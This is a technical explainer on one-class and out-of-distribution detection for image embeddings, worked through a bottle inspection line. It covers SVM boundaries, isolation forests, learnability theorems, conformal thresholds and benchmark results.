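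In 94 standardised columns, the squared distance between two normal images averages 188. With σ = 1, their similarity is e⁻⁹⁴, which is effectively zero. With σ = 9.7, the square root of 94, it is a usable 0.37. If σ is far too large, similarity becomes an almost linear function of squared distance, and the boundary approaches a sphere. According to scikit-learn's documentation, there is no exact formula for setting the bandwidth σ, and the OC-SVM is sensitive to outliers in its training data. Someone should therefore check the training images before fitting one.

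SVDD and the OC-SVM give the same boundary when the kernel depends only on the difference between the two embeddings, as the Gaussian kernel does. K(x, x) is then the same for every image, so the term that distinguishes the two optimisation problems is constant, and they have the same solution when C = 1/(νN). Geometrically, the transformed points all lie on the surface of one sphere, and the OC-SVM's hyperplane and SVDD's ball can cut off the same cap.

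With a linear kernel, which is the ordinary dot product, the OC-SVM and SVDD draw different boundaries. If the training points cluster around (5, 5), the OC-SVM draws a straight line between them and (0, 0) and accepts everything beyond it, including (500, 500). This is the open boundary Moya complained of. SVDD draws a circle around the cluster.

### The isolation forest

An isolation forest cuts up the space at random and counts how many cuts it takes to separate a point from the rest, instead of measuring distance. It relies on the assumption that unusual points take fewer cuts to separate. Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner (2018) give the full procedure in *Extended Isolation Forest*. The usual settings are 100 trees and 256 images per tree.

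1. Draw 256 training embeddings at random.
2. Pick a column at random, then a cut value at random between the smallest and largest values in that column. Send embeddings below the cut to the left branch and the others to the right.
3. Repeat step 2 within each branch until it holds a single embedding or lies 8 cuts deep (8 is the base-2 logarithm of 256).
4. Build 99 more trees in the same way, each from a new random draw.

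To score a new image, the program passes its embedding down each tree and records the path length h(x), the number of cuts on the way to the end of a branch. If the branch stopped with several training embeddings still in it, the program adds an estimate of the further cuts needed to separate them. For n embeddings the estimate is

c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n

where H(i) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i, or roughly ln(i) + 0.577. The final score compares the average path E[h(x)] over all the trees with the average to be expected for the sample size:

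s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)]/c(n))

For n = 256, H(255) is about 6.12 and c(256) is about 10.2. An image with a mean path of 6 scores 2^(−6/10.2), or about 0.67. A mean path of 12 gives about 0.44, and a mean path of 10.2 gives exactly 0.5. (A path can be longer than the 8 permitted cuts because of the added estimate. A branch that stops at depth 8 with 11 embeddings left counts as 8 + c(11), or about 12.)

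With a single column, no simulation is needed to find the average path. Zheng and colleagues derive an exact formula for trees that grow until every point stands alone. For sorted training values x₁ to x_n, the expected depth of x_i is

Σ_(j=2 to i) (x_j − x_(j−1))/(x_i − x_(j−1)) + Σ_(j=i+1 to n) (x_j − x_(j−1))/(x_j − x_i)

For training values of 1, 2, 3 and 10, the average path lengths are 2.28, 2.88, 2.50 and 1.24. The value 10 has the shortest because the first cut falls between 3 and 10 with probability 7/9, which isolates it immediately.

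### Where the random cuts go wrong

The example worked because the 10 was in the training data, but a one-class detector trains only on normal images. If the training values are just 1, 2 and 3, their expected depths are 1.5, 2 and 1.5. Every cut falls between 1 and 3, so a new image of brightness 10 or 1,000 always takes the same branch as the training image of brightness 3 and has the same expected depth, 1.5. Zheng and colleagues prove that, for any one-dimensional training set, every value above the largest training value has the same expected depth as that largest value.

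The forest does better than this suggests when there are many columns. An image beyond the training range in several columns takes the outermost branch at each cut on those columns. Few training points usually lie in that region, so the path tends to be short. But moving the image further out along those columns doesn't change its score. A forest might well flag a slightly overexposed bottle, but it can't give a grossly overexposed one a higher score if both lie past the range in the same columns.

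An isolation forest gives a foreign image a high score only if some training image was extreme in the same way. Sternby, Thormarker and Liljenstam (2020), in *Anomaly Detection Forest*, regard this as a basic mismatch between isolation forests and one-class learning. The rare normal training images that create short paths also cause false alarms, because new normal images like them end up in the same short branches. Pelletier (2024) shows in *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method* that the forest is effective at detecting isolated points within a finite sample, but this is less reassuring in production, where a foreign image was never in the sample.

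Their remedy is to place some cuts outside the range of the data. Once a branch holds no more than a tenth of the tree's sample, their program stops dividing the training points and puts each new cut beyond them, at most one standard deviation past the tree's smallest or largest value. One side of such a cut is empty, and a new point that falls there gets a short path. These cuts also work on a column that is constant throughout the training data, such as the empty bucket for very bright pixels, which an ordinary forest can't split. Trained only on normal data, this method beat the ordinary forest on most of the 14 public datasets they tried, though it lost on a few.

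Hariri and colleagues identified a different fault, which arises because each cut involves only one column. In two dimensions, all the cuts are therefore horizontal or vertical, and those that pass through a dense cluster continue into the empty space on either side. For a round cluster centred on (0, 0) with a standard deviation of 1, a point near (4, 0) lies in a band of many cuts and gets a longer path than a point near (3, 3), which is about equally far out. With two clusters, at (0, 10) and (10, 0), the bands cross near (0, 0) and (10, 10) and create "ghost" clusters, where the forest gives low scores although there are no data. On a production line where green bottles always arrive under a bright lamp and clear ones under a dim lamp, a green bottle under the dim lamp might fall in a ghost cluster.

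The extended isolation forest tilts the cuts at random angles. Hariri and colleagues trained both versions on 2,000 points and then added 200 anomalies. The AUROC rose from 0.869 to 0.999 for the two clusters and from 0.809 to 0.924 for points along a wave-shaped curve. These toy datasets were chosen to show the fault, so the results are weak evidence of how much the extended version would help with image embeddings.

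Tilted cuts are a problem for mixed embeddings because each cut depends on a weighted sum of columns. The columns with the widest ranges dominate that sum, which makes the forest sensitive to units. Latent features would again outweigh the pixel histogram unless the builder standardised the columns first. *Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities*, a 2026 paper, makes the dependence on direction adjustable by varying how often the cuts line up with each axis. Points that are unusual along an axis separate faster when the cuts are closer to perpendicular to it. A builder could presumably use this to give the 30 histogram columns more influence. Tilting does not fix the flat scores far from the data, however, because the cuts still pass through the region that the training points occupy.

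### Training the embedding and the boundary together

All these methods take the embedding as given. Deep SVDD, which Ruff and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a neural network so that its outputs for the training images gather around a fixed centre a:

minimise (1/N) Σ ‖φ(x_i; W) − a‖² + a penalty on large weights

φ(x; W) is the network's output for image x, and W stands for its weights. The OOD score is the squared distance ‖φ(x; W) − a‖². In principle this solves the problem that ran through the choice of embedding, where features trained for another task may leave out what the detector needs.

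The objective has a trivial solution. A network that outputs the centre a for every image has a distance of zero on the training set, but it also gives every foreign image a score of zero. Builders guard against this by fixing the centre before training and removing the bias terms from the network's layers, since those would let it produce the same output for every image. These precautions rule out the easiest forms of collapse, but they don't ensure that the network keeps the information needed to detect a new defect, because the objective is computed only on normal images and doesn't penalize losing that information.

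Perera and colleagues describe a conflict between compactness (images of the normal class should have similar features) and descriptiveness (images of different classes should not). Normal images alone can only enforce compactness. One approach in their survey also trains the network to classify labelled images from an unrelated collection, so it has to keep features that distinguish different objects. Another uses only normal images, rotating or shifting each one and training the network to recognise which change was made.

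Deep SVDD seems risky for a line with about a thousand pictures, because it has to train a whole network on the data that the other methods use only to place a boundary.

### Cost, memory and the number of columns

The figures below are for the bottle line, with 1,195 images and 94 columns. For simplicity, all the images count as training data.

| Method | Work in training | What the detector stores | Score far from the training data |
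| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mahalanobis distance | One pass over the images and one matrix inversion | About 8,900 numbers | Keeps rising |
| Nearest neighbours | None | All 112,330 numbers | Keeps rising |
| OC-SVM, Gaussian kernel, ν = 0.05 | At best quadratic in the number of images | At least 60 embeddings, or 5,640 numbers | Levels off outside the boundary |
| Isolation forest | 100 trees of 256 images, however many images there are | At most 25,500 cuts | Levels off, possibly inside the boundary |
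| Deep SVDD | Training a neural network | The whole network | Depends on the network |

At this scale the classifiers' computing requirements hardly matter, since computing the embedding takes far more work than scoring it. They matter for large collections. Training an OC-SVM on 100,000 images involves 10 billion pairwise similarities, which take up 80 gigabytes if each is stored as an eight-byte number. scikit-learn includes an approximate version, recommended above about 10,000 images, whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of images. A nearest-neighbour method needs no training, but it has to search the stored images for every new one. The forest needs at most 800 comparisons per image (8 cuts in each of 100 trees), whatever the size of the training set.

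Every method gets worse at detecting a change in a single column as the number of columns grows. Suppose the 94 columns are independent, bell-shaped and standardised. A normal image's squared distance from the mean averages 94, with a standard deviation of about 14. If a new defect pushes one column 4 standard deviations out, which would almost never happen by chance, it adds only about 16 to the total. Many normal images differ from the average by that much. With 512 columns the standard deviation is 32, so the defect is even harder to detect. Nearest-neighbour scores and the Gaussian kernel rely on similar sums, so they have the same problem.

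The forest doesn't sum over the columns, but it still dilutes a shift in a single column. A path of 8 random cuts includes a given column out of 94 about 8% of the time, so about 92 trees in 100 don't use it. All the methods detect a shift much more easily when it moves many columns at once, as a change of lighting does to the histogram.

### Setting the threshold

Most of these methods come with a default boundary. For the OC-SVM it is b, and for the isolation forest in scikit-learn it depends on a setting called contamination, the supposed share of outliers in the training data. Contamination changes only the threshold, not the trees or the ranking of the images. At 0.05, the detector flags the 5% of training images with the highest scores. In a clean training set those are all normal images, so contamination sets the false alarm rate on the training data. If it is set to "auto", the detector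 uses the original method's fixed threshold, a score of 0.5, and the builder can't choose how many normal images it will flag.

Scores on the training images don't reliably predict scores on new ones. The nearest-neighbour method is the clearest example, because every training image is its own nearest neighbour at distance zero. The OC-SVM with a tiny bandwidth also accepted all of its training images but none of the new ones.

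The builder therefore has to set aside the normal images for the threshold before training anything, including the network that produces the embedding. Suppose the builder of the bottle detector holds out 200. After fitting the detector to the others, the builder scores these 200, sorts the scores, and puts the threshold λ at the tenth highest. The rule S(x) ≥ λ then flags 10 of the 200, or 5%. The procedure works for any of the methods, and it replaces b, ν and contamination as the means of controlling false alarms. (ν still affects the shape of the OC-SVM's boundary.)

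With only 200 held-out images, the 5% false alarm rate is approximate. The standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95/200), or about 1.5 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be between 2% and 8%. With 2,000 held-out images, the range narrows to about 4% to 6%. There are also provable limits on the false alarm rate, assuming future normal images come from the same source as the held-out ones.

Held-out images are often less representative than their number implies. Two hundred frames from the same hour are nearly identical, so they carry much less information than 200 frames from different weeks. If they all come from one sunny morning, the detector will flag far more than the intended 5% of normal bottles on a dull afternoon. Held-out images should cover the line's ordinary variation, including different work shifts and batches.

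Choosing σ or k, or deciding between an OC-SVM and a forest, also requires out-of-distribution examples, which in practice are often synthetic.

### What the flags are worth

Suppose a production line photographs 10,000 bottles a day, and 1% of the images are shifted. The detector catches 80% of the shifted images and raises false alarms on 5% of the normal ones, so it flags 80 of the 100 shifted images and 495 of the 9,900 normal ones. Only 80 of the 575 flags, or about 14%, are correct.

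In general, if a share π of the images is shifted, the detector catches a share d of those, and it flags a share f of the normal images, then the share of flags that are right is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The result depends heavily on π, which the detector's builder doesn't control.

| Shifted images | Correct flags per day | False alarms per day | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
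| 0.1% | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |

On an ordinary day, an inspector who opens every flagged image will therefore find mostly sound bottles in normal light, and may stop checking before the lamp fails. If 1% of images are shifted and the detector still catches 80% of them, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.8% for half the flags to be correct. Raising the threshold lowers the false alarm rate but usually lowers the detection rate as well.

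A detector with a lower AUROC can still raise more useful alarms. On email traffic data with only about 0.01% anomalies, Sternby and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.89 for the ordinary isolation forest and 0.85 for their own method. But their method ranked some of the anomalies at the top, where an inspector would find them. Its average precision, which summarises the share of correct flags across all thresholds, was 12%, against 0.2% for the ordinary forest. They argue that average precision is the better guide when people can inspect only a few alarms.

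The same detector looks much better as a filter for a retraining set, where false alarms do little harm. Of the 9,425 images it lets through, only 20 are shifted, so the share of shifted images falls from 1% to about 0.2%.

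## What can be proved about detecting the unknown

A builder who has only normal images can estimate a detector's false alarm rate but not its detection rate. Several theorems give the assumptions about out-of-distribution images that the builder needs to guarantee detection.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, set out the problem. All the training images come from the ID distribution. In use, a share π of the images comes from an OOD distribution that the builder has never sampled, and the rest come from the ID distribution. For a one-class detector, the risk is the overall error rate:

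R = (1 − π) × R_in + π × R_out

R_in is the share of ID images that the detector flags, and R_out is the share of OOD images that it accepts. With 5% false alarms, 80% detection and π = 1%, the risk is 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.2, or 5.15%. A detector that accepts everything has a risk of only 1%, so low risk at a single value of π doesn't show that a detector works. The builder also doesn't know π. Fang and colleagues therefore look for a learning method that does well at every π, which requires it to keep both errors low.

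Detection is called learnable if some method's expected risk approaches the lowest risk available as the training set grows, at a rate that holds for every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration. Whether detection is learnable therefore depends on which pairs are considered. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that without any restriction on the OOD distribution, no method can guarantee better than chance. *GradPCA* (2025) states that for any fixed detector and any ID distribution, some OOD distribution makes the detector no better than guessing. For example, if the OOD distribution consists entirely of images that the detector accepts, the detector catches none of them and still raises its usual false alarms on ID images.

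### Overlap and rigid boundaries

Suppose the brightness of normal images is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and that of foreign images from 8 to 18. A fifth of each kind falls between 8 and 10. A detector that flags this range has R_in = 0.2 and R_out = 0, and one that accepts it has R_in = 0 and R_out = 0.2. If π is 0.1, accepting the range gives a risk of 0.02 and flagging it gives 0.18. If π is 0.9, the two risks swap. The training images look the same in both cases, so no method can choose correctly in both.

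Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable only if, for every π, the lowest risk in the class of detectors equals (1 − π) times the lowest R_in plus π times the lowest R_out. In the example, both minimums are zero, since one detector can accept everything and another can flag everything. But at π = 0.5, no detector has a risk below 0.1, so the condition fails. Because the set of all possible pairs includes overlapping ones like this, detection is not learnable over that set for any class containing two detectors that disagree about some image.

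Fang and colleagues next consider all pairs of distributions whose supports (roughly, the sets of images they can produce) don't overlap. They prove that detection is still not learnable if the class of detectors meets three conditions: every image is flagged by at least one detector in the class, there is no limit on how many images a detector can accept, and the class has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can divide into accepted and flagged in every possible way. For detectors that accept a single interval on a line, it is 2 rather than 3, because no interval can accept the outer two of three points and flag the middle one.

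Now let normal images have brightness 1 or 3, equally often, and let every foreign image have brightness 2. An interval detector can accept all the normal images and miss every foreign one, or catch every foreign image and reject half the normal ones. The better compromise again depends on π. In ordinary supervised learning, a finite VC dimension is enough because the learner can find the best compromise from labelled examples of both normal and foreign images, but here it has no foreign examples.

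A similar result holds for AUROC, which doesn't depend on π. If a class of scores can rank any chosen image as the most unusual, and its pairwise rankings have VC dimension d, then detection is not learnable over disjoint pairs once there are at least (28d + 14) × ln(14d + 7) possible images, or about 1,470 for d = 10.

Fang and colleagues also prove that a suitable neural network can learn to handle every disjoint pair if and only if the number of possible images is finite. Digital photographs meet this condition, since a 224 by 224 colour image with 256 levels per value has 256^150,528 possible versions. But the result doesn't guarantee a detector that would be useful in a factory. A detector that memorised its training images and flagged everything else would also count as learning in this sense, because it would never accept a foreign image and would stop raising false alarms once it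 had seen nearly every possible normal one. Photographs from a real production line hardly ever repeat exactly, so this detector would flag nearly every bottle.

### What a gap makes possible

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of learnability. Under uniform learnability, the builder can say in advance how many training images will be enough for every pair of distributions under consideration. Under non-uniform learnability, the method always eventually stops with a good detector, but the number of images it needs depends on the distributions and may have no upper limit across them.

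Disjoint supports, meaning that normal and foreign images never overlap, are not enough for even the weaker kind of guarantee. Suppose the brightness of normal images is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a method trains on 1,000 of them. Now suppose instead that the normal range has a gap one billionth wide, and every foreign image has a brightness inside it. The chance that any of the original 1,000 images would have landed in the gap is at most one in a million, so the method almost always returns the same detector as it would without the gap. That detector has to flag the brightness in the gap to catch the foreign images. Since the gap could be anywhere, the method has to flag almost every brightness, and it would then reject almost every normal image if there were no gap. The same argument applies to methods that use more training images, with a narrower gap.

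Garov and Chaudhuri calculate that every method has an expected risk of at least π(1 − π) on some disjoint pair. At π = 0.1 this bound is 9%, only one percentage point below the 10% risk of accepting everything.

The picture changes if every foreign image is more than a known distance τ from every normal one. Fang and colleagues call this far-OOD detection, a stricter meaning than the term has in benchmarks. The detector accepts a new image if it lies within τ of some training image. In effect it draws a ball of radius τ around each training point, which makes it a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 and a threshold of τ. No foreign image can fall inside a ball, so R_out is zero. The false alarm rate falls as the balls fill up the normal region, and if that region has a known maximum diameter, the builder can calculate how many training images are enough:

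1. Divide the region into M small cubes whose diagonal is τ. Once a cube contains a training image, the detector accepts everything in that cube.
2. Ignore each cube that holds less than ε/M of the normal images. Together, the ignored cubes hold less than ε.
3. After N training images, any one of the other cubes is still empty with probability at most e^(−εN/M). The chance that at least one of them is empty is therefore at most M × e^(−εN/M).
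4. Set this chance equal to δ and solve for N, which gives N = (M/ε) × ln(M/δ).

With that many images, the false alarm rate is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose the normal region is 10τ across and both ε and δ are 0.05. With one column, 20 cubes are enough and N is about 2,400. With two columns, the proof uses up to 800 cubes and N is about 155,000. With the 94 columns of the bottle embedding, it uses up to about 10^215 cubes. This is a worst-case figure. Real embeddings probably fill only a small part of the space, so far fewer images may be enough, but the theorem gives no guarantee for a detector trained on a thousand bottles.

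Without a limit on the region's size, no fixed number of training images is enough for every factory. Suppose a factory has 1,000 equally common types of bottle, each more than 2τ from the others. 500 training images cover at most 500 types, so the detector rejects at least half of all normal bottles. A factory with more types would need more images. For any particular factory, however, the false alarm rate approaches zero as training images are added, so detection is non-uniformly learnable.

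The assumption that the builder knows τ is awkward, because nobody can measure the distance to foreign images without having some. If the builder guesses too high, the balls may reach into the foreign region, and if too low, the detector needs many more normal images.

Assuming a smooth density can replace assuming a gap between the supports. A density f is Hölder continuous if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C × ‖x − y‖^γ for fixed constants C and γ, which limits how quickly it can change. If the normal density is smooth and the supports are disjoint, the normal density must fall gradually to zero toward the foreign region. This rules out the hidden gap, because a builder with enough data would see the density dip around it. A detector can then accept the cubes that contain many training images and flag the sparse ones. Assuming that the foreign density is smooth also works, because few foreign images then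 lie close to normal ones.

Garov and Chaudhuri also consider normal regions that are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. The natural detector accepts the convex hull of the training points, the smallest convex region that contains them. But if nearly all the normal images lie on a circle, the hull is a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners, so the detector flags almost every new normal image. Requiring the normal images to have a density excludes this case, since a circle has no area.

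| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| Gap of more than τ | Yes | If the normal region has a known maximum diameter |
| Disjoint supports, smooth ID or OOD density | Yes | If the normal region has a known maximum diameter |
| Disjoint supports, convex normal region (two or more columns) | No | No |
| The same, and the normal images have a density | Yes | No, even with a known maximum diameter |

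Knowing the general shape of the normal region can help more than knowing it is convex. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem as learning a region from examples inside it. It recounts a classic result about a method for cases where the true region belongs to a known family. The method accepts a point only if it lies in every member of the family that contains all the training data. This works with a sample size known in advance exactly when the finite intersections of the family's members have a finite VC dimension.

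If the normal region is a box with sides parallel to the axes, the method accepts the smallest such box around the training points. Intersections of these boxes are also boxes, so their VC dimension is finite. For 94 columns, a standard calculation shows that about 31,000 normal images are enough for an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence. If the normal region is everything on one side of a straight line, the intersections include polygons with any number of sides, so their VC dimension is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds. The open boundaries Moya criticized are therefore also a problem in theory.

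### What the embedding does to the assumptions

A detector receives only embeddings, so the assumptions have to hold for the embeddings, not just the images. Disjoint sets of images can map to overlapping sets of vectors, and no detector can separate images that share a vector. For example, if the embedding is a pixel histogram, a centred logo and an off-centre one can have the same vector.

Suppose one vector represents 10% of normal images and 50% of foreign ones, and π = 0.1. Accepting that vector adds 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 to the risk, while flagging it adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. So the best detector accepts it and misses half the foreign images, and more training data won't help. Garov and Chaudhuri prove more generally that if the supports overlap, every detector has a risk above some positive minimum.

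Using a random sample z from a VAE as the embedding guarantees overlap. The encoder's noise is normally distributed, so any image can produce any vector, though usually with a tiny probability. Using the mean vector μ instead avoids this problem.

An embedding can also shrink a gap without closing it. If it maps two images that are 10 apart to vectors that are 0.1 apart, a detector with a threshold of 1 treats them alike. A well-trained network may instead widen the gap between images with different contents. It also reduces the number of columns, which makes the result of the cube calculation much less discouraging. Experiments are needed to show whether real embeddings keep the two kinds of images apart.

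### Low density depends on the coordinates

It seems natural to call an image unusual if the normal density is low at its embedding. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that this rule can fail even when the builder knows the density exactly. Density is probability per unit of length, area or volume, so it changes when the coordinates stretch. For an increasing function f of one column,

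p_new(f(x)) = p_old(x) / f′(x)

where f′(x) is how much f stretches the scale at x.

Suppose 80% of normal images have brightness spread evenly between 0 and 4, and the other 20% between 4 and 8. The densities are 0.2 and 0.05, so the brighter images look more unusual. Stretching the lower half of the scale eightfold makes it run from 0 to 32 and moves the upper half to between 32 and 36. The densities become 0.025 and 0.05, so the dimmer images look more unusual, even though the images and the information about them are the same. A camera setting that expands the dark tones stretches the scale similarly.

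Replacing each brightness with its percentile makes the density equal everywhere, so no image looks unusual. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a builder can obtain almost any ranking by stretching a single column. Holding the overall distribution fixed doesn't solve this, because with two or more columns, some continuous change of coordinates leaves a standard normal distribution unchanged but swaps the densities of a chosen normal image and a chosen foreign one. A VAE that packs its training images around the origin may therefore still put foreign images near the centre.

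They also built a picture of 15,625 pixels, almost all shades of black, with a few white ones. People would call the white pixels anomalies. But the white pixels' colour values were so close together that their density matched that of the black ones, and a density rule would flag only one shade of dark grey.

Other scores also depend on the choice of coordinates. Changing a column's units does not affect the Mahalanobis distance or the isolation forest, but stretching part of the column's range affects both. The isolation forest changes because the stretched part receives more of the random cuts. Choosing 64 latent features and 30 histogram entries is therefore a guess about which changes will matter.

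Le Lan and Dinh's argument assumes that the normal density is positive everywhere, because no stretching can raise a density that is exactly zero at a foreign image. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath instead assume that the normal and foreign distributions have disjoint supports, and they blame the failures of density-based detectors on badly estimated densities. Le Lan and Dinh counter that even slight Gaussian noise in the pixels makes every density positive. A builder with a finite training set can't tell a density of zero from a very small one, so the choice of coordinates matters in practice under either assumption.

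Dividing the density of normal images by a second density, meant to describe foreign images, removes the dependence on coordinates because stretching the coordinates changes both densities by the same factor. But the builder then has to guess what foreign images look like.

### A guarantee on false alarms

Limiting false alarms requires no assumption about foreign images. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, start with any one-class classifier and a calibration set of n normal images that played no part in training it. With higher scores meaning more unusual, the conformal p-value of a new image x is

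p(x) = (1 + the number of calibration images that score at least S(x)) / (n + 1)

The detector flags the image if p(x) is at most the chosen false alarm rate, say 0.05.

Suppose a detector has 19 calibration images and flags a new image when p is 0.05 or less. If the new image scores higher than 3 of them, the other 16 score at least as high, and p is (16 + 1)/(19 + 1), or 0.85. If it scores higher than all 19, p is 1/20, or 0.05, and the detector flags it. When the new image is normal, each of the 20 images is equally likely to have the highest score (ignoring ties), so the probability of a false alarm is exactly 1 in 20. With fewer than 19 calibration images, p is always above 0.05, so the detector can't flag anything.

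The rule from the previous section sets the threshold at the tenth highest of 200 held-out scores. This is a conformal threshold, so its false alarm rate on new images averages 10/201, just under 5%. The OC-SVM's ν, by contrast, limits only the share of training images outside the boundary.

The calculation requires the new normal image and the calibration images to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but *ConfHit* (2026), which applies the same idea to generative design, notes that independence isn't necessary. If the calibration images all come from one sunny morning, they are not exchangeable with new images from a dull afternoon, and the guarantee doesn't apply.

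The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the builder might have collected. With 19 images, there is a 13.5% chance (0.9^19) that they all score below the top tenth of normal images, which makes the actual false alarm rate higher than 10%. Bates and colleagues show that with 100 calibration images and a target of 10%, the actual rate can exceed 15%, while with 1,600 it is very unlikely to exceed 12%. They also give a stricter p-value whose guarantee holds for at least 90% of calibration sets, or any other share the builder chooses. This p-value is larger, which makes detection harder. With 1,000 calibration images, an ordinary p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.038.

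An unlucky calibration set distorts the p-values of all the images tested against it, so those p-values are not independent. Fisher's method, a common way to combine p-values into one test of a whole batch, assumes independence. Bates and colleagues calculate that if the batch is three times the size of the calibration set, the method's false alarm rate rises from a nominal 5% to about 20% for large samples.

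The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure remains valid despite this dependence. It limits the expected share of flags that are false, which is what an inspector cares about. For m images and a limit q, it sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most kq/m, and flags the images with the k smallest p-values. But with 10,000 bottles a day, 200 calibration images and q = 10%, it has to flag at least 498 bottles or none, because no p-value can be lower than 1/201. If only 100 bottles are shifted, it will almost certainly flag none. A day without flags counts as having no false ones, so the guarantee still holds.

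A conformal threshold doesn't guarantee that a detector will catch any abnormal images, because the proof involves only normal ones. For example, a detector that scores images at random would have valid p-values and flag 5% of normal bottles, as intended, but it would also flag only 5% of broken bottles.

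## Benchmark experiments: which features and which detectors find foreign images

The theorems don't establish whether real embeddings separate normal images from foreign ones, so researchers test this with images from other datasets. They train a classifier on one labelled dataset and fit the detector to the same training images. They then score held-out images from that dataset, which count as ID, and images from a dataset with different classes, which count as OOD. The AUROC measures how well the scores separate the two sets.

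The in-distribution images usually come from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, where networks train quickly because the images are only 32 by 32 pixels. Foreign images often come from SVHN (house numbers), LSUN (scenes such as bedrooms and churches), TinyImageNet (200 of the ImageNet categories) or Textures (patterns such as stripes). In a stricter design, the network trains on some classes of a dataset, and the remaining classes serve as the foreign images. Both sets then share a source and differ mainly in content.

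Most of these studies use the reversed FPR95, which counts accepted OOD images.

### One-class SVMs on a classifier's features, 2019 to 2024

The early results looked excellent. In 2019, Abdelzad and colleagues fitted an OC-SVM to the averaged output of one early layer and compared it with three scores from the end of the network, namely the maximum softmax probability, a Mahalanobis distance, and ODIN. ODIN divides the raw class scores by a constant (1,000 in this test) before applying the softmax. It also alters every pixel slightly to raise the network's confidence, which tends to rise more for ID images than for foreign ones.

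On CIFAR-10, with a VGG-16 convolutional network, the early-layer detector separated ID images from LSUN with an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.960 for ODIN, 0.955 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.902 for the softmax score. The gap was wider on CIFAR-100, where the OC-SVM, with pixel changes like ODIN's, reached 0.964 against LSUN and the softmax score reached 0.737. These results are somewhat inflated because Abdelzad and colleagues tuned the size of the pixel changes on a fifth of the foreign images and chose the layer using TinyImageNet, one of the test sets.

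A test on larger images the next year was much less favourable. Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *Are open set classification methods effective on large-scale datasets?*, trained an 18-layer ResNet on 500 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and used the other 500 as foreign images. They fitted an OC-SVM to the network's deep features and tuned its settings on random noise, so that no method was tuned on test data. Their measure resembles the AUROC, but an ID image counts as a success only if the detector accepts it and the classifier labels it correctly. The classifier was 78% accurate, so a perfect detector would score about 0.78 and a random one about 0.39.

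On the unseen classes, the OC-SVM scored 0.632, below the plain softmax score at 0.688 and ODIN at 0.714. The Mahalanobis distance came last of the six methods, at 0.502. The measure favours confidence scores because they also tend to reject images that the classifier gets wrong, so the OC-SVM was probably not quite as far behind at recognising foreign images as these figures suggest. But it did not show the advantage seen on CIFAR.

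The features seem to have been a bigger problem than the boundary. When Roady and colleagues trained a second network with indoor scenes as known outliers, the OC-SVM scored 0.719 using that network's features, about the same as the softmax score at 0.717. Their explanation is that an ordinary classifier becomes sensitive to differences between its own classes and learns to ignore others, including some that would mark an image as foreign.

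In *Efficient out-of-distribution detection via layer-adaptive scoring and early stopping*, Wang, Zhao and Chen (2024) fitted an OC-SVM to every layer instead of choosing one. They standardised each layer's averaged features and used the highest layer score as the image's OOD score. To set the kernel's bandwidth without foreign images, they made artificial outliers by moving training points at the edge of the normal region further out. They also retested the 2019 detector, choosing its layer with iSUN, another set of scenes. The table gives AUROCs for VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The 2019 detector's results are for the version without pixel changes.

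| Foreign images | Softmax, 2019 test | Early layer, 2019 test | Softmax, 2024 test | One chosen layer, 2024 test | All layers, 2024 test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSUN | 0.902 | 0.982 | 0.863 | 0.880 | 0.880 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.876 | 0.959 | 0.857 | 0.871 | 0.886 |
| SVHN | 0.891 | 0.973 | 0.911 | 0.917 | 0.952 |
| Textures | not tested | not tested | 0.877 | 0.922 | 0.973 |

The single-layer detector lost 10 points against LSUN between the two tests, while the softmax score lost only 4. Wang and colleagues point to a flaw in earlier experiments that may explain part of this. LSUN and TinyImageNet photographs are larger than 32 by 32 pixels, and many researchers had shrunk them by linear interpolation, which leaves jagged artefacts that make the images easy to spot. An early layer, which responds to fine texture, would benefit most from such artefacts. Wang and colleagues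 used a better resizing method. Resizing can't be the whole explanation, because SVHN's digits are already 32 by 32 pixels and the single-layer detector lost almost 6 points on them too. The two teams also trained their own networks and used different images to choose the layer.

In the 2024 test, there was also no single early layer that worked best for all foreign images. The fifth layer was best for SVHN and the last layer for LSUN. On a mixture of five foreign datasets, the AUROC was 0.60 at the first layer, 0.90 at the third, 0.66 at the ninth and 0.92 at the thirteenth and last. Combining all thirteen layers gave 0.94.

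Most of the combined detector's gain over the softmax score came from images that look unusual, rather than from ordinary-looking photographs of unfamiliar things. With VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, the combined detector beat the softmax score by 0.93 to 0.76 on Textures and by 0.97 to 0.63 on plain-coloured squares. On LSUN the two were level at about 0.73, and with a 34-layer ResNet the combined detector did worse, at 0.65 against 0.76. On a production line, such a detector might therefore be better at detecting a strange colour cast than a new defect.

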